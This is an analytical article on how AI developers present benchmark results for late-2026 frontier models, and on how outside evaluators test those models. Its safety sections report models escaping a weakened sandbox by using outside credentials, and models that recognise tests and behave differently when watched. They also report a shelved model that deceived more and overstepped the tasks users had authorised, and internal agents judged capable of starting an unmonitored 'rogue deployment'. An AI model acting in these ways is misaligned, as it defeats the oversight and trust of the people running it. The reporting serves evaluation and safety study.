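Anthropic also lowered Fable's prices from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, and eight days later OpenAI made the same cuts for Astra. Two separately designed networks are unlikely to cost the same to run, so the prices probably reflect competition more than the efficiency of either model.

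### The scores Anthropic chose

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with two older Claude models, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 14 benchmarks. These are six of them, with scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to existing software | 49.1 | 32.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
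| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming by agents | 69.9 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4 | 31.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research by agents | 74.6 | 52.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 89.3 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 41.3 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 | – |

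Anthropic's new model, Fable 5.2, got the best score on 12 of the 14 tests. Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on AutomationBench. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 came first under a fixed marking scheme but finished slightly behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 when judges rated the finished work.

The size of the improvement depends on the older model chosen as the baseline. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 is 16.7 points ahead of Fable 5.1 but only 3.6 points ahead of Opus 5.5, the best earlier model, which Anthropic released later in September. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was out of date within eight days, when GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it.

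Some rows are of little use for comparison with rivals. Three have no competitor's score, and on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, each company's models attempted different tasks. The cybersecurity rows also use Mythos 5.2, which most customers cannot buy. On Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, which uses 1,829 software vulnerabilities already published by others, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic presented this as 10.2% more than Opus 5.5 found. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models are roughly level on its other evaluations.

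In one testimonial, Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This may be consistent with the gain on Anthropic's own test, CVE Rediscovery, though it sounds far larger. The share of vulnerabilities that the model missed on that test fell by about half, from 21.7% to 10.4%, and Mozilla had already used earlier Claude models to fix the easy vulnerabilities in Firefox. Grinstead's account is useful because it concerns real software, but Mozilla worked with Anthropic all year, and a developer has no reason to publish a disappointed customer's opinion.

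Anthropic's showpiece results are harder to interpret. One of its engineers had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, using more than 1,000 subagents over eight days. A similar team of subagents took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. An earlier research version of Claude took 11 days, but the comparison means little without the size of the earlier team. These examples show that the model can do such things at least once, but not how often it fails or what an attempt costs.

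Anthropic also tested the model on many benchmarks that it left out of the table. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* collects them, and many show little improvement. It also includes the formalisation of Fermat's theorem as a test, on which the score for the largest teams rose from 21% to 35%. This result is more informative than the 30-hour record. On ProgramBench, Fable 5.2 scored 85.6%, below both Fable 5.1 (87.6%) and Opus 5.5 (91.2%). It also scored slightly lower than earlier Claude models on two medical tests, HealthBench and PhysicianBench. Anthropic attributed the PhysicianBench decline to noise, which may be right, but some of the model's small gains could then be noise as well.

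### The scores OpenAI chose

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises better results with fewer output tokens, and many of its claims include both a score and a cost. In the boldest, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at about 5% of the cost.

According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Fable 5.2's result came from its maximum reasoning setting and Astra's from a setting called "xhigh". The two models have the same list prices for input and output tokens, so the twentyfold difference in cost must come mostly from the number of tokens they used. Part of that difference is due to Astra's efficiency, and part to the choice to compare it with a model running at its maximum reasoning setting.

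The models' scores also cover different sets of tasks. Astra's is an average over all 122 tasks and Fable's over 113, because Fable's safeguards redirected the other nine to an older Claude model. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, scoring 100% on the other nine would have raised its average by 9 × 50 / 122, or about 3.7 points. The exclusion could account for much of the 5.5-point lead but probably not all of it.

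OpenAI's claim about science is easier to check. It said that Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, so Astra would score about 77%, two or three points ahead of Fable 5.2, if both companies used the same score for the older model.

Anthropic claimed the lead on FrontierCode 2.0. OpenAI's launch used the same benchmark to compare two of its own models, reporting that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. The result helps customers choose between those two models, but it does not show how either performs against Fable 5.2.

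A developer can also change which benchmarks it reports. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it left out GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work, as TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 points on a successor, GDPval v2, while generating 22% fewer tokens. OpenAI built the new test and ran it internally.

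### What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmarks on every developer's models. On its Intelligence Index, with each model at its highest setting, Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and GPT-6.2 Sol 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). The order is reversed on Agents' Last Exam. At "high", one of its lower settings, Fable scored 62, the same as Astra, so its lead comes entirely from letting it reason for longer.

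The firm's cost figures support OpenAI's claim that Astra became more efficient. The average task on the index cost $6.24 with GPT-6 Astra and $4.00 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of 36%. The 20% cut in token prices alone would have lowered the cost to about $5.00. The rest of the fall came from using fewer tokens or from OpenAI's 60% cut in the price of rereading stored input.

Artificial Analysis also tests what models do when they do not know a fact, a behavior neither launch highlighted. Its AA-Omniscience test allows a model to decline to answer. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

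Suppose that Astra and Argon each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, Astra would answer about 24 incorrectly and decline 16, while Argon would answer one or two incorrectly and decline the rest. The rate does not show which model is wrong more often, because a model that knows more has fewer questions to guess at. But it would matter to a user who cannot check the answers. The Intelligence Index ranks Astra above Carbon.

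On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 and Gemini 4 Carbon 169.8. Epoch AI's trend line for earlier reasoning models would have reached about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of it. Anthropic's own version of the index gives Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4, so the developer's figure is again higher.

Fable 5.2 did poorly on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that the model placed small orders, paid 40% more for its stock and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps. It had identified the benchmark and Andon Labs' practice of publishing cases of misbehaviour. Its low score may partly reflect caution about being watched, so awareness of a test can distort measurements of ability as well as safety.

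### Causes the developers gave

Anthropic's launch page describes what Fable 5.2 does better than earlier models but does not attribute the improvement to any cause, such as a new base model, more compute, better data or more RL.

OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, which could partly explain the model's better scores on tests of office work. It had given only a little more detail about GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, which covers almost everything a developer does. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company also mentioned "targeted training for professional environments" and more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. The training compute cannot be calculated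 from the number of GPUs without the type of chip, the length of the run and the utilisation.

Better evidence came after the launches, when the two companies were arguing about how to limit AI development. OpenAI published the pretraining loss for GPT-6.2 Astra five days after the model's release, and Anthropic published the loss for Fable 5.2 25 days after its release. Fable 5.2's loss is lower than Fable 5.1's, so better pretraining probably contributed to the gain, a conclusion nobody could have drawn from the benchmark table.

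### How benchmark scores mislead

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known case of a developer submitting a different model to a leaderboard from the one it released. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had placed second on LMArena, where people vote between anonymous answers, with a score of 1417. That score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came about 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and it tightened the rules.

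*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers at Cohere and several universities, identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before launching Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. If each score had a standard error of 10 points, for example, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high on average.

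Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software project and a description of a bug, and the model must write a fix that passes a hidden set of tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 but stopped reporting it in February 2026, after finding that the leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. The models had evidently seen them in training, a problem called contamination. The tasks come from public projects, whose code AI developers routinely collect for pretraining.

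OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found flaws in at least 59% of them, or about 82 tasks, which make up 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. A model would struggle to score much above 84% unless it had memorised those details. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more contamination instead of more skill.

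A sound test can still measure the wrong thing. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to its finding that maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Cognition, a coding company, responded to this weakness with FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% on that benchmark is much lower than leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, but it is probably a better guide to how useful a model is at work.

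A benchmark also stops being useful for comparing the best models once they solve nearly all of it. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, up from 7.8% for its predecessor. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, up from 83.0%. A stronger model could gain at most 0.1 and 2.4 points on these tests, too little to distinguish it from Astra.

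The ARC-AGI-3 results also depend on the harness, the software that feeds the test to the model and manages its memory and tools. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness and 97.7% with Anthropic's own. The harness accounts for the difference of almost 19 points, so comparing the higher score with a rival's result on the standard harness would wrongly credit that gain to the model.

Effort settings cause a similar problem, because a model that reasons for longer usually scores higher and costs more. In Anthropic's table, most scores come from each model's highest setting, but the FrontierCode row shows the two Fable models at "xhigh" and Gemini 4 Carbon at "medium". Mowshowitz attributes Fable 5.2's higher score on AutomationBench (51.4%, against 42.5% for Opus 5.5) essentially to spending more. Comparing one score per model doesn't show whether the higher score comes from a better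 model or from more spending. Developers could solve this by plotting each model's score against its cost at every setting and comparing models at equal cost. Anthropic's system card presents some results roughly this way.

### METR's capability update of November 2026

METR designed its time horizon to avoid the ceiling on ordinary benchmarks. The unit is hours of human work, so the scale has no maximum, but METR still needs tasks that the best models fail.

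METR was already running short of long tasks in February 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the longest tasks in the collection, so METR could establish that it was better than its predecessors but not how much better. The upper end of the interval is 13 times the lower end, which is equivalent to about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

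On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the team added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

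These results suggest that the benchmarks in launch tables give a one-sided picture of progress. Programs can check the answers to most benchmarks and most RL tasks, so a new model can improve a great deal on these benchmarks but much less at deciding which experiment is worth running. But judgement is harder to score, and METR's own staff decided which evaluations were useful, so these results are less precise than a pass rate.

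Longer tasks are also harder to use in tests, because METR has to know how long they would take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that each new test costs more than the last as models improve, because people who can do the work must be paid to attempt it. METR estimates the times for the longest tasks, because no person has finished them.

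ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore much more reliable than the horizon for any one model, which is what customers look for at a launch.

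Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that real work inside the companies is messier than any benchmark, and that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can handle there has grown much more slowly since June than METR's chart would predict. OpenAI reported on 18 November that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By METR's measure, Opus 4.6 had passed 50% on 12-hour tasks nine months earlier. The comparison is not quite fair, since OpenAI's researchers give their agents harder work as the agents improve, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions.

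### Safety tests and their limits

Unlike launch posts, system cards address whether the developer considers a model safe to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In each area, OpenAI has set "High" and "Critical" levels that call for stronger protection. The card includes tests for both levels in biology but only for the Critical level in cybersecurity, which suggests that OpenAI already treats the models as having reached High in cybersecurity.

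Crossing such a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 with safeguards that send risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and risky biology requests to Opus 5. In early testing, these safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. Customers might find the model more capable as a result, even if the network itself had not improved.

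Anthropic also measured how often its models misbehave by running more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. It made most of the tasks impossible to solve without escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

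The fall is large, but Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. The problem is not specific to Claude. METR's *Notes* describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

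Outside evaluators make this evidence more credible, though they work on terms that the developers set. The AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. METR disclosed that it had evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication. It estimated the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

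### Models that developers held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The *Wall Street Journal* described more deception and more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. The deciding evidence therefore concerned the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous ability such as hacking. The press accounts give neither the scores nor the pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly. OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks after the Reuters report.

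From early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations because it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a disruptive model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards meant to keep users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. The two models' equal losses suggest that they share a base model. If they do, the public got this level of ability about four months after Anthropic began to hold it back in February.

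Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a model that the company was using internally but had not released. The relevant threshold was the early warning for automated research, which METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed. This threshold governs precautions inside the company, so crossing it would not by itself explain why Anthropic had not released the model. If this is the unreleased August model in Anthropic's loss figures, which may be an early version of Fable 5.2, it may just have been unfinished.

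Developers can use a model internally as soon as they consider that safe, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a separate section on internal deployment. The best released model is therefore usually weaker than the best existing one. In figures Anthropic published in December, an unreleased model from November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's own index. That is about six months of progress at the pace Anthropic measured up to Opus 4.6, or about three months at twice that pace. OpenAI's unreleased model had a pretraining loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, equivalent to about two months of progress at the 2026 rate. These gaps may overstate how much better a model the companies could sell, since an unreleased model may not have finished post-training or safety testing, or may be too expensive to run.

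Conclusions about the pace of progress can also depend on whether internal models are counted. Mowshowitz argues that the public Claude models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the internal models make a lasting acceleration much more likely. Outsiders cannot make that comparison from launch documents.

METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. Benchmark tables published at launch would not have revealed this. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones notes in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked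 out. Should they be?* (2026) that such access still depends on each company's own policy.
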